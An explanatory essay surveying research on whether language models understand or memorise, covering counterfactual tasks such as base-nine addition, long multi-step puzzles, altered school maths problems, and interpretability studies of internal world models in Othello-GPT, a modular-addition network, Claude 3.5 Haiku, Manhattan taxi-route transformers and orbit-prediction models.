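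Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch the next version, ARC-AGI-4, in the first quarter of 2027 and to change what it tests, with tasks that require genuinely new ideas as well as the use of known ones. Most people rarely come up with such ideas, yet we do not usually say that they understand nothing. A model that failed ARC-AGI-4 could still generalise broadly as Chollet defined it in 2019, since coping with unforeseen situations does not always require a new idea.

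## Experiments that alter familiar tasks to expose memorisation

ARC-AGI gives a model rules it has not seen before. Other experiments change one detail of tasks that models already do well, such as addition, simple ciphers or school mathematics problems. The solution method stays the same, so a model that has learned it should do about as well as before, while one that relies on remembered answers should do much worse.

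### Adding in base nine

In base ten, 27 + 62 is 89. Base nine uses the digits 0 to 8, so you carry when a column reaches nine instead of ten. Seven plus two is nine, so you write 0 and carry 1. Two plus six plus the carried 1 is also nine, so you write 0 and carry 1 again, and the answer is 100. Someone who understands why we carry in base ten should be able to do this after a short explanation.

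Suppose a tester asks a model to add 27 and 62 in base nine, where the correct answer is 100. If the model answers 89, it has ignored the instruction and added in base ten. (89 isn't even a base-nine number, because it contains a 9.) If it answers 80, it has handled the overflow in the first column but failed to carry the 1. The answer 81 is the correct total in base ten, so the model probably converted the numbers to 25 and 56, added them, and didn't convert back. An accuracy score marks all three answers wrong, but only 89 looks like recitation. A single correct answer proves little, since a model might guess a round number like 100, so the tester needs many sums. Sums like 21 + 34 don't help, because the answer is 55 in both bases.

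In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and Google's PaLM 2 on eleven "counterfactual" tasks, which are familiar tasks with one assumption changed. One of these tasks used base-nine addition. The table shows the accuracy on two-digit sums of GPT-4, the best of the four at addition, when it answered directly, when it was prompted to think step by step, and when it worked step by step after seeing 16 worked examples.

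| Base | Direct answer | Step by step | Step by step, with 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82% | 60% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 23% | 39% | 88% |
| 10 | 100% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 38% | 57% | 87% |
| 16 | 63% | 74% | 89% |

Wu and colleagues checked whether GPT-4 understood what "base nine" meant by asking it which number follows a given one (in base nine, 20 follows 18). It was right 90 per cent of the time, but still got most of the base-nine sums wrong.

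Accuracy fell on the other tasks too. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4 worked out the output of 74 per cent of short programs in Python, which numbers the items in a list from 0, but only 25 per cent in an invented language that was identical except that it numbered them from 1. It judged whether chess openings were legal with 88 per cent accuracy in the normal game and 54 per cent when the knights and bishops swapped starting places. Guessing would have given 50 per cent.

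However, the last column of the table is evidence against pure recitation. There are 5,184 possible sums of two two-digit numbers in base nine, so 16 examples cannot supply the answers to the rest. In base eight, a single example raised GPT-4's accuracy from 60 to 97 per cent. The model must already have had most of a general method for adding, which it often failed to apply without help. Wu and colleagues say that reasoning and reciting can coexist. They also found that models which did better on the normal tasks mostly did better on the altered ones, which we would not expect if the normal scores came from memory alone.

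### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks of equal difficulty

A fall in accuracy is evidence of memorisation only if the altered task is no harder than the original. Wu and colleagues admit they could not always ensure this. Sums in base nine, for example, have slightly more digits on average than sums in base ten. In another task, the model had to name a particular note of a well-known tune in an unusual key. A musician might recall the note in the usual key and then transpose it, which takes two steps instead of one.

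The results for the other bases help separate difficulty from familiarity. Programmers often use bases eight and sixteen, but hardly anyone uses nine or eleven. Base sixteen ought to be harder than base nine for someone used to base ten, because it needs six extra digits, written as letters. Yet GPT-4 did much better in base sixteen, with or without step-by-step reasoning, so familiarity, rather than difficulty, explains the gap. But people are also better at what they have practised, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 had no general method.

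McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned in *Embers of Autoregression* that a system trained to predict web text would do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even if the task has nothing to do with likelihood. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. In one, the model decodes a message by moving every letter a fixed number of places back in the alphabet, a procedure that is the same whatever the message says. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one. When the task was to reverse a list of words, it got 97 per cent right for likely answers and 53 per cent for unlikely ones.

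The frequency of the task also mattered. A shift of 13 places is over 100 times as common on the web as a shift of 12, though neither is harder to undo. GPT-4 correctly decoded one sentence shifted by 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning". When the same sentence was shifted by 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". A person who miscounted the letters would probably produce gibberish. GPT-4's answer is fluent but unrelated English, as we might expect from a system that generates plausible text when it fails to follow the procedure.

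Human results can show whether one version of a task is harder than another. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) compared scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. People did better on the 2025 exam, so it was probably no harder, but the models did worse. The 2024 exam had been online longer, and Shojaee and colleagues suggest that some of its questions may have leaked into the training data.

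Another solution is to pair two versions of the same task that differ only in whether the people and things in them are familiar. *MemoReason* (2026) does this, and criticises earlier tests for comparing real and fictitious documents that also differed in their questions, sentence structure or the position of the evidence. Models still did worse on the fictitious versions, and a difference in difficulty is a much less likely explanation here.

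Most of these studies tested no people. Wu and colleagues suppose that humans could adapt to the altered tasks given enough time, but did not test this, so we don't know how well an ordinary adult would do arithmetic in base nine. In their logic task, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 99 to 83 per cent when the premises contradicted common sense. People also judge logical arguments less accurately when the conclusion is hard to believe. Psychologists call this well-established effect belief bias, and they don't take it as evidence that people cannot reason at all.

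### Problems with many steps

Other experiments keep the rule the same but make the problem longer. A model that has learned to multiply should be able to multiply bigger numbers, even if less reliably.

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. GPT-4 got 59 per cent of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right. The researchers then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes in its training data, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. Including the intermediate steps in the training did not fix this.

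Dziri and colleagues drew each calculation as a graph, with a point for every intermediate result, to see how the models reached their answers. For 7 × 49, these results include 63 (from 7 × 9), the carried 6, and 28 (from 7 × 4). The pieces of a calculation had appeared in a model's training data more often when the model answered correctly than when it answered wrongly. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models match pieces of a problem to pieces in their training data, without learning the whole procedure.

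On one set of four-digit by two-digit multiplications, 82.3 per cent of the *correct* final answers followed written working with at least one error. A pupil who copied the answers from the back of the book might produce similar work. Correct answers after faulty working are better evidence of memorisation than a low score would be, although a model's written steps don't always reflect how it arrived at its answer.

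Dziri and colleagues also argue mathematically that such models will fail on long problems. If each step is correct with probability 1 − ε and the errors are independent, all n steps are correct with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.01, a model completes 10 steps without error 90 per cent of the time, but 100 steps only 37 per cent of the time. This is correct, but it applies equally to a person who never checks their work. The argument is about reliability, and it is much weaker if the system can notice and correct its mistakes.

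Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, can do that to some extent. In 2025, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their best-known puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Claude was nearly perfect with 5 disks (31 moves). The models began to fail at about 8 disks (255 moves), and their accuracy fell to zero as more were added. They also wrote less reasoning as they approached that point, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt did not help.

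The paper attracted a lot of attention and an equally quick reply. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which Claude Opus largely wrote, made three main points:

- A list of moves takes about 10 tokens per move, so with 13 disks or more the answer would no longer fit within the limit of 64,000 tokens. Models sometimes stopped earlier and said that they did not want to make the answer too long.
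- In another puzzle, pairs of people have to cross a river under certain restrictions. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, no solution exists, yet the researchers marked the models wrong for not finding one.
- When Lawsen asked models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, they usually wrote a correct one.

The second point is decisive for the affected puzzles. The first explains failures on the longest problems, but a solution for 8 disks needs only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the token limit. The third is weak, partly because Lawsen ran few trials. It is also the wrong test for this purpose, because a program for the Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise that a model could write from memory.

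In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated both puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves at a time to get round the output limit. The model still ran into trouble at around 8 disks, so the output limit was not the only problem. On solvable river crossings, it succeeded with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four, but struggled with four or five pairs when the boat held three, where very few sequences of moves work.

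Even a sudden collapse in accuracy need not mean that a model lacks the method. A model that makes each Hanoi move correctly 99.7 per cent of the time would solve 91 per cent of puzzles with 5 disks, 46 per cent with 8 and 5 per cent with 10, without any change in how it works. I expect many people would also make a mistake if they had to write out 1,023 moves in one go, but neither team tested people.

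A constant error rate does not explain all the results, though. Claude made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. It also failed after about 4 moves of a river crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that river crossings of that size are rarer on the web, so familiarity may have mattered more than length.

### School problems with altered details

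GSM8K is a popular collection of more than 8,000 school mathematics word problems. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh et al., 2024), also from Apple, turned 100 of them into templates and produced 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. The researchers tested 25 models, from small open ones to GPT-4o and o1-preview. Most did worse on the new versions, and the researchers suggested that LLMs copy reasoning steps from their training data and are incapable of genuine logical reasoning.

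The drop in score varied widely between models. Google's small Gemma 2 9B fell from 87 to 79 per cent and Microsoft's Phi-2 from 53 to 41, but GPT-4o fell only from 95.0 to 94.9. This part of the study is therefore no evidence that GPT-4o had memorised the answers.

Some of the smaller drops in accuracy may be due to chance or to harder arithmetic. The ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* argued for stricter statistics in such studies. Mirzadeh and colleagues defend their own test, but accept that their results would not be statistically significant under the post's assumptions. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and found a significant change in only eight. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which accounted for some of the remaining effect.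 For five of the eight models, the change was not significant under any of the four other prompt formats they tried.

A second experiment by Mirzadeh and colleagues had much larger effects. They gave each problem an extra detail that sounds relevant but should not change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five and answered 185. On problems of this kind, GPT-4o scored 63 per cent and o1-preview 77 per cent. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini scored 18 per cent, down from its 85 per cent on the original questions.

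*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reran this experiment with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its altered questions, so the rerun used new ones that Claude wrote. At first the scores fell about as much as in the original study. Then another model, GPT-5.5, checked the added details and kept only those that were clearly irrelevant, 117 out of 945. On the questions with these details, all three models did about as well as they did without them.

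GPT-4o is the most informative case because it was tested in both studies. Its accuracy fell by about 32 percentage points in 2024 but barely fell on the filtered questions, so the improvement came from the questions and not from a better model. One explanation is that GPT-4o had been making reasonable guesses about ambiguous details, such as a second price for the same item. But the filter may also have removed the most misleading distractions, and the kiwi problem is hardly ambiguous.

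Children make similar mistakes. In a French study from around 1980, primary school pupils heard how many sheep and goats were on a ship and had to say how old the captain was. Most combined the numbers and gave an age. They could add, but they had learned that every number in a school problem is there for a reason. A model trained on thousands of such problems may have picked up the same habit. This is a failure of understanding in one sense, because both the pupils and the model answered without taking account of what the question meant, but it doesn't imply that they had memorised the answers.

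### Correct definitions and wrong applications

Exams for people often contain only a few questions on each topic. This works because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways, and a few well-chosen questions can rule out most misunderstandings. For example, someone who can clearly explain an ABAB rhyme scheme can nearly always recognise one.

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) argue that correct answers to a few well-chosen "keystone" questions can show that a person understands a concept, but not that an LLM does. They used surveys of people to help build their tests. The models they tested, including GPT-4o, could answer keystone questions correctly and still fail to apply the concept. For example, a model might define a rhyme scheme correctly and then supply a line that doesn't rhyme. The title refers to the fake villages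 that Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

These failures are harder to dismiss than a low score in base nine, because applying a simple definition is not obviously more difficult than stating it. It may be more difficult for a model, though. Definitions are common on the web, whereas rhyming depends on how words sound, and a text-only model has no audio in its training data. A rhyme test may therefore partly measure a lack of information about sound. This explanation doesn't apply to concepts whose use requires only text.

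Like Chollet's chess programs, a model that passes a professional exam may lack other abilities that a person with the same mark would have. By the same reasoning, a mistake that would be a sign of deep confusion in a person may be a sign of a much narrower problem in a model.

### Old failures and new models

Most of the evidence above is about models from 2023 to 2025, but people still cite these experiments as if they described current systems. This habit prompted the rerun in *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*. A new model differs from an old one in size, data and training, and may not share the old one's weaknesses, as GPT-3's success on Bender and Koller's arithmetic problems showed.

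A later model's success here can be as ambiguous as success on ARC-AGI, because developers can easily generate millions of practice sums in base nine. To test whether a model has learned what a number base is, a tester could use a rarely practised base, such as 23, or combine two changes that previous tests made separately.

Patterns of errors are more useful than scores here, because a theory about how a model works can predict such patterns. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated part of their earlier study with o1-preview, an early reasoning model. It did far better than its predecessors on rare versions of tasks. For example, it formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9 per cent accuracy, and from the first letters with 100 per cent. These scores alone do not show that the old weakness on rare versions had gone.

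Yet o1-preview decoded 92 per cent of ciphers when the answer was most likely and only 47 per cent when it was least likely. It also wrote many more tokens of reasoning for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones, although it got almost all of both right. Sorting words into reverse alphabetical order looked as easy for it as normal sorting, but when the researchers chose words that all began with "i", it did substantially better at normal sorting. McCoy and colleagues had predicted such effects from the way LLMs are trained, and the effects persisted despite a large improvement in overall accuracy.

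Small models trained by reinforcement learning have shown an even clearer pattern. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) describes problems that change a basic rule, for instance by putting addition before multiplication, so that 2 + 3 × 4 would be 20 instead of 14. A model with 7 billion parameters fell from 75 to 41 per cent on the altered problems, and one with 3 billion fell from 64 to 36. When the order of operations changed, the model ignored the new rule and used the normal one. This is like answering 89 in base nine, and it is more direct evidence of habit than the low scores are.

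Both models are tiny by the standards of late 2026, so the leading models may not do the same. If they do still favour familiar answers, testers will need problems hard enough to produce some errors to detect this, or will have to compare how much reasoning the models write for common and rare versions of a task. Even then, we can only guess at the method from behaviour. Researchers can examine a network's internal activity directly to investigate whether it carries digits or recalls sums.

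## Looking inside the models for representations of the world

By the internal-model criterion, a network that adds by carrying digits understands addition, and one that recalls memorized sums does not, even if both get the same score. To apply the criterion, we must define what counts as a model of something, then check whether a network contains one and uses it.

### What counts as an internal model

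Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, proposes a version of the criterion that applies to machines as well as people. A system understands some property of a thing, such as which moves are legal in a game, to the extent that it meets four conditions:

- It contains an adequate model of the thing, meaning one good enough for the predictions in question.
- The model tracks the property by capturing real regularities, without memorising examples.
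- Stable links, which Freeborn calls bridge principles, connect parts of the model to parts of the thing.
- The system can use the model to derive predictions that are at least roughly right.

A regularity is real in this sense if it allows a shorter description of the data than a complete list and also holds for new data from the same source. A look-up table fails this test because it grows with every example. For a neural network, the links include the rules that turn moves or words into tokens and the network's scores into an answer. The links must be fixed in advance, or an observer could make almost any output look right by reinterpreting it afterwards.

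Understanding of this kind comes in degrees. The astronomer Tycho Brahe could predict where Mars would be by filling in the gaps between his observations. Kepler understood more because he could derive the positions from an elliptical orbit, and Newton understood still more because he could derive the ellipse from a law of gravity.

Freeborn argues that current neural networks often meet the conditions, but that their understanding is usually "fractured". They tend to have many local rules that each work for some inputs, instead of a few principles that cover everything, and their internal variables seldom match the ones a scientist would choose. In Freeborn's account, a flexible network can fit its data in many ways, and training often finds a patchwork of local rules first. Once the patchwork predicts well, the loss puts little pressure on the network to reorganise.

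Even very simple systems can easily meet the conditions. In one of Freeborn's examples, a network with 4,481 parameters learns to assign a number to each point in space, and the points assigned zero form the surface of a doughnut. Freeborn counts the system as understanding that the doughnut has one hole. But an ordinary program supplied by Freeborn extracts the surface and counts the holes. The main text treats this program as part of the system, while a footnote describes the surface extraction as the human investigator's tool. If the extraction is not part of the system, the system cannot derive anything about holes.

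Freeborn studies small networks with a single, well-defined task, where researchers know exactly what a correct internal model would contain. Freeborn leaves LLMs for later work because they raise two questions that people often confuse: whether LLMs understand language, and whether understanding language gives them an understanding of the world.

### Probes and interventions

As a network processes a text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers train a probe on the activations for many inputs, each labelled with a fact such as "this square is empty", then test it on new inputs.

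A successful probe is weak evidence of an internal model for two reasons. First, a powerful enough probe could calculate the fact itself from the activations, which preserve much of the input even in an untrained network. Researchers therefore try the same probe on an untrained network, and they have more confidence in linear probes, which only compute weighted sums. Second, the network may not use the information the probe finds, which can be present in the activations without affecting the output.

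Much of the evidence about large models is of this kind. For example, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found linear representations of space and time in Meta's Llama 2 models. This shows that a model trained on text can organise information about places and dates in a way that matches the world. Researchers have to intervene on the model to show that it relies on this information when it answers.

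Researchers leave the input alone, change the model's activations until the probe detects a different fact, and check whether the model's output changes to match. They also need to compare the effect with that of other changes of the same size, because almost any large change to the activations will alter the output somehow.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment of this type uses Othello, a two-player game on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of discs all over the board, and those colours keep changing.

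In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style model to continue lists of moves from the board game Othello. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. The model was never given a board or any rules, and nothing in its input indicated that D3 is next to D4. One version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games.

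After training on the random games, the model made an illegal first choice 0.01 per cent of the time in new games, compared with 93 per cent before training. To check that it wasn't recalling whole games, the researchers trained another version without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This version made illegal choices 0.02 per cent of the time.

They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20 per cent of squares in every layer, but slightly more complex ones were wrong on as few as 1.7 per cent. On an untrained network, the same complex probes were wrong on about 26 per cent, so most of the information they detected came from the network's training.

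The linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the network instead classifies them as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. With these labels, a linear probe was right on up to 99.6 per cent of squares. The network's use of "mine" and "yours" is a mild example of what Freeborn means by internal variables that differ from ours.

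Li and colleagues tested whether the network used its internal board by editing that board. They gave the model part of a game and altered its activations until the probe read one square differently, for instance black instead of white. This changed which moves would be legal. If the edited board had nine legal moves, they took the model's nine most likely moves and counted as errors the illegal moves among them and the legal moves left out. Over 1,000 cases, the average number of errors was 2.68 without the edit and 0.12 with it. In another 1,000 cases, they used boards that no legal sequence of moves can produce, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model cannot have learned those positions from its training games, so this is strong evidence that it works out moves from an internal board.

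Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network often computes the right moves in an earlier layer than the one where its internal board is complete. It may use shortcuts, since most empty squares are legal moves late in a game. Editing the internal board still changed the network's moves correctly in late positions, so it apparently uses both the board and shortcuts.

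Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether Othello models use the board when they learn something new. They trained models briefly on small invented tasks in which the correct answer depended only on the position. If a model uses the board, it should give the same answer for two lists of moves that lead to the same position. Their transformer (the type of network used in LLMs) scored 0.70 out of 1 on this test, and an untrained one scored 0.71. When the researchers trained models to output the board itself, the boards often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the same next moves as the true board. They concluded that the models track only enough of the board to find legal moves.

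The two results are compatible. A network can use its internal model of the board for the task it was trained on without starting from that model on every new task. A person with a clear picture of the board would probably do both, so Othello-GPT has the internal model but lacks some of the flexibility that usually comes with one.

### How a small network adds on a clock

Researchers have almost completely described the method used by the network mentioned earlier, which memorised sums on a clock and then found a general rule. Freeborn repeated the experiment with a 113-hour clock, on which 110 + 5 gives 2, and trained the network on 60 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network's accuracy on the other pairs stayed low for a long time and then rose sharply to almost 100 per cent.

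Neel Nanda and other researchers worked out the method in 2023. The network treats each number as a rotation. It combines the rotations for a and b into one for a + b, and then gives every possible answer c a score built from terms of the form

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

where k is a whole number. This equals 1 if c is the right answer. One term is not enough, because with k = 1 the neighbouring wrong answer scores 0.998. With k = 40, however, that neighbour scores −0.61. The network adds the terms for a few values of k, and only the right answer scores highly on all of them. It never has to subtract 113, because a rotation of more than a full turn comes back round by itself.

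Schools don't teach addition this way, but the structure matches that of the sums, the network uses it, and it works on pairs of numbers that were not in its training data. Freeborn treats this as an especially clear case of understanding. The network got past the patchwork because the task had a simple rule that it could represent, and because training penalised large parameters, which favoured compact solutions. Freeborn notes that without that penalty, such a network goes on memorising indefinitely.

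### Beliefs about a hidden source

In Othello the moves determine the board, but the subject, mood and intentions of a text's writer are hidden, and a reader can only judge what they probably are. In 2024, Adam Shai and his co-authors studied a simple version of this situation by training transformers on tokens from artificial sources that switch at random between a few hidden states. An ideal observer of such a source would assign a probability to each state and update these probabilities after every token.

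With three hidden states, each such belief is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. For one of the sources, the beliefs an ideal observer can reach form a fractal. When the researchers fitted a linear map from the transformer's activations to the triangle, the mapped activations formed the same fractal.

This is more than next-token prediction seems to require. Suppose that a source emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, so a system that kept only what it needed to predict the next token could discard the first bit. It would then be unable to predict the third. Shai and his co-authors trained a transformer on a source of this kind and found that its activations distinguished sequences with the same next-token probabilities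 but different probabilities for later tokens.

The linear map is a kind of probe, so this part of the evidence shows that the beliefs are present, but not that the network uses them. The test is also hard to repeat on ordinary language. Nobody knows the hidden states behind the text on the web, so there is no correct shape to compare an LLM's activations with.

### Tracing a production model

Andrew Ng wrote in *Does AI Understand the World* that he had "little doubt" that LLMs trained on human text also build world models. Li and colleagues' experiment cannot show that, because it used a game with 60 tokens and exact rules, and they left natural language to future research. In March 2025 Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of its commercial models.

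Individual units in such a network are hard to interpret because each responds to many unrelated things. The researchers built a substitute for parts of the network from components called features, which more often correspond to one recognisable concept. They traced which features influenced which others as the model answered a prompt, then checked the main steps by suppressing or adding features in the original model.

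In one test, the researchers asked the model for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line ended in "rabbit". Before it had written any of that line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. So the model had chosen the last word in advance and composed the line to end with it, which shows that a system can output one token at a time and still consider more than the next token.

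The model's addition was more piecemeal. For 36 + 59, one path estimated the size of the total, while another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the total ends in 5. Together they give 95, because a range such as 88 to 97 contains only one number that ends in 5. The network described earlier, which could not choose between 75, 85 and 95, had the final-digit path but only a very rough version of the estimate. Yet when asked how it got its answer, Claude described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

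Claude's explanation was wrong, so we cannot use a model's account of its own method as evidence about that method. The error does not show that Claude fails to understand addition, since people are often wrong about how they do things, such as how they catch a ball. Freeborn cites a separate study in which Nikankin and others found that LLMs do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than with memorised answers or the true rule.

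In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) make a similar point about LLMs in general. Freeborn reports their observation that a single model handles different tasks by different internal processes, only some of which look like understanding. A trace of one prompt is therefore a poor guide to how the model handles another. Anthropic's researchers said that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and those prompts may not be typical.

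*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) mentions an argument by Lepori and others that an LLM may form a representation of the world while reading a prompt and still be unable to use it for later predictions. According to the paper's title, including a few worked examples in the prompt partly remedies this. Like GPT-4's improvement at base-eight sums after one example, this suggests that a model's failure on a question asked without examples is weak evidence that it lacks the relevant knowledge.

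Some critics think no discovery of this kind could show understanding. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) claims that a more expressive internal representation brings a system no closer to meaning. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* is more cautious. It accepts that the representations may track the world, but points out that on some theories meaning also requires acting in the world or taking part in a community. These objections dispute whether such representations amount to understanding, not the experiments themselves. Someone who holds such a theory would still object if the internal model were perfect, just as Searle would still deny that a system understands if its answers were perfect.

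### The taxi model and its impossible map

Other critics accept that an internal model would matter but argue that networks often lack a coherent one. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 one-way links. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "south-west". Some models were trained on the shortest routes and others on random ones.

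The models did extremely well on the usual tests. Nearly 100 per cent of their next turns were legal, and 97 per cent of the routes from the model trained on shortest paths were the shortest possible. But checking whether moves are legal can be a very weak test. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect 4 with columns 1,000 discs high, in which a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in over 99 per cent of positions.

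The researchers therefore tested longer continuations. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, a model that has an accurate map should accept the same directions after either one. On this "compression" test, where a perfect score is 1, the model trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 and the one trained on random routes scored 0.50. The researchers also drew the street map implied by the second model's directions. It had streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. A map drawn from correct directions, with random errors added at the same rate as the model's, was much closer to Manhattan, so the model's mistakes were not just occasional random errors.

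As a practical test, the researchers forced the models to take detours. At random points they replaced a model's next turn with the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability, and checked whether it still reached the destination. The model trained on shortest routes succeeded 99 per cent of the time with no detours, 66 per cent when they replaced 1 per cent of its turns, and 6 per cent when they replaced 10 per cent. The model trained on random routes was unaffected when they replaced 10 per cent of its turns, but its success rate fell to 51 per cent when they replaced 75 per cent.

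LLMs showed similar inconsistencies. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in a set about where three people were sitting. But it scored only 0.21 on compression, because it often gave different answers about what could still be true after two sets of clues that left the same possibilities open.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the model trained on random routes and found a good map. From its activations, they could identify 99.6 per cent of the intersections with at least 90 per cent accuracy, and they recovered 89 per cent of the streets they tested. In 200 cases, they also changed the encoded position to a different intersection one move from the destination. The model then chose the correct turn for the new position 93 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent when they inserted a random intersection and never when they changed nothing.

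They argue that the model fails because it confuses one intersection with another. It stores thousands of intersections in a small space, so their representations overlap. When the signal for the current intersection is weak, the model can make a turn that would be legal at a different one. This happens mostly after at least 60 moves, when the destination is still at least 20 moves away. Such situations make up 0.1 per cent of training but 5.4 per cent of the test that produced the strange map. Confusing intersections would also explain why the errors looked worse than random ones.

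To confirm this, Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct position throughout each ride. The model's success rate on their version of the detour test rose from 63 to 72 per cent. This supports their explanation, but 28 per cent of the rides still failed, so the explanation may be incomplete. Their reply also covers only the model trained on random routes. In the model trained on shortest routes, they could reliably identify just 13 per cent of the intersections, so the original verdict still seems right for that model.

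### Orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues' 2025 study took up the step from Kepler to Newton. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, giving it the positions of the planets and asking for the next ones. Its predictions for new systems were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² measures how much of the variation a prediction accounts for, and 1 is the maximum.)

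They then trained it briefly to predict the gravitational force on each planet. According to Newton's law, this is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where the m's are the masses of the sun and the planet, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that already used this law should need only a little data to learn the new task. For our own solar system, the researchers supplied 1 per cent of the true forces, and the predictions for the rest were poor. They trained it on other systems too, and used a program to search for the formula that best matched its answers. In five different samples they got five different formulas, all nonsense. One made the force depend on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and ignored distance altogether. The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that had been given the true masses, positions and velocities.

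Part of this test may be unfair. The formula for force requires a planet's mass, but a list of positions contains very little information about mass, because a heavy planet and a light one follow almost the same path around the sun. This cannot fully explain the poor predictions, however, because they were also poor in our solar system, where the masses never change.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found a more basic problem in how the original model represented positions. The model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, and at the start of training it had no information that token 3,000 was close to token 3,001. Even after training, the best linear prediction of a coordinate from the model's representation of its token had an R² of only 0.86. Without accurate positions, the model cannot accurately calculate the distances that gravity depends on.

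Liu and colleagues therefore used ordinary decimal coordinates in a simpler simulation, and added noise during training so that the network learned to recover from small errors. What the network learned depended on how many earlier positions it was given. With 100, a probe could read the dimensions of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, R² was about 0.9 for the ellipse and 0.999 for the force. Two points do not determine an ellipse, but the next position is roughly the current one, plus the last movement, plus a small correction for gravity. To make that correction, the network has to compute the force.

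A transformer can acquire something like Newton's law, but researchers who already knew the law had to arrange the training to favour it. The evidence also comes from probes without interventions. The networks that saw more of the past fitted ellipses and made better predictions, so training for accuracy alone would favour Kepler's model over Newton's. This is consistent with Deutsch's distinction between explaining and predicting.

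### Whether a good internal model means broad generalisation

Ngo's opponents could accept that networks contain models of some things and still ask, as Chollet does, whether those models help with anything new. The taxi experiments provide the most direct comparison because Beckmann and colleagues measured both the internal map and success on detours in the same five networks.

| Training | Intersections reliably identified | Streets recovered | Success with detours |
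|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 12.7% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Shortest routes, with variations for traffic | 17.1% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Random routes, large model | 99.6% | 89.2% | 63.1% |
| Random routes, small model | 99.7% | 81.9% | 77.5% |
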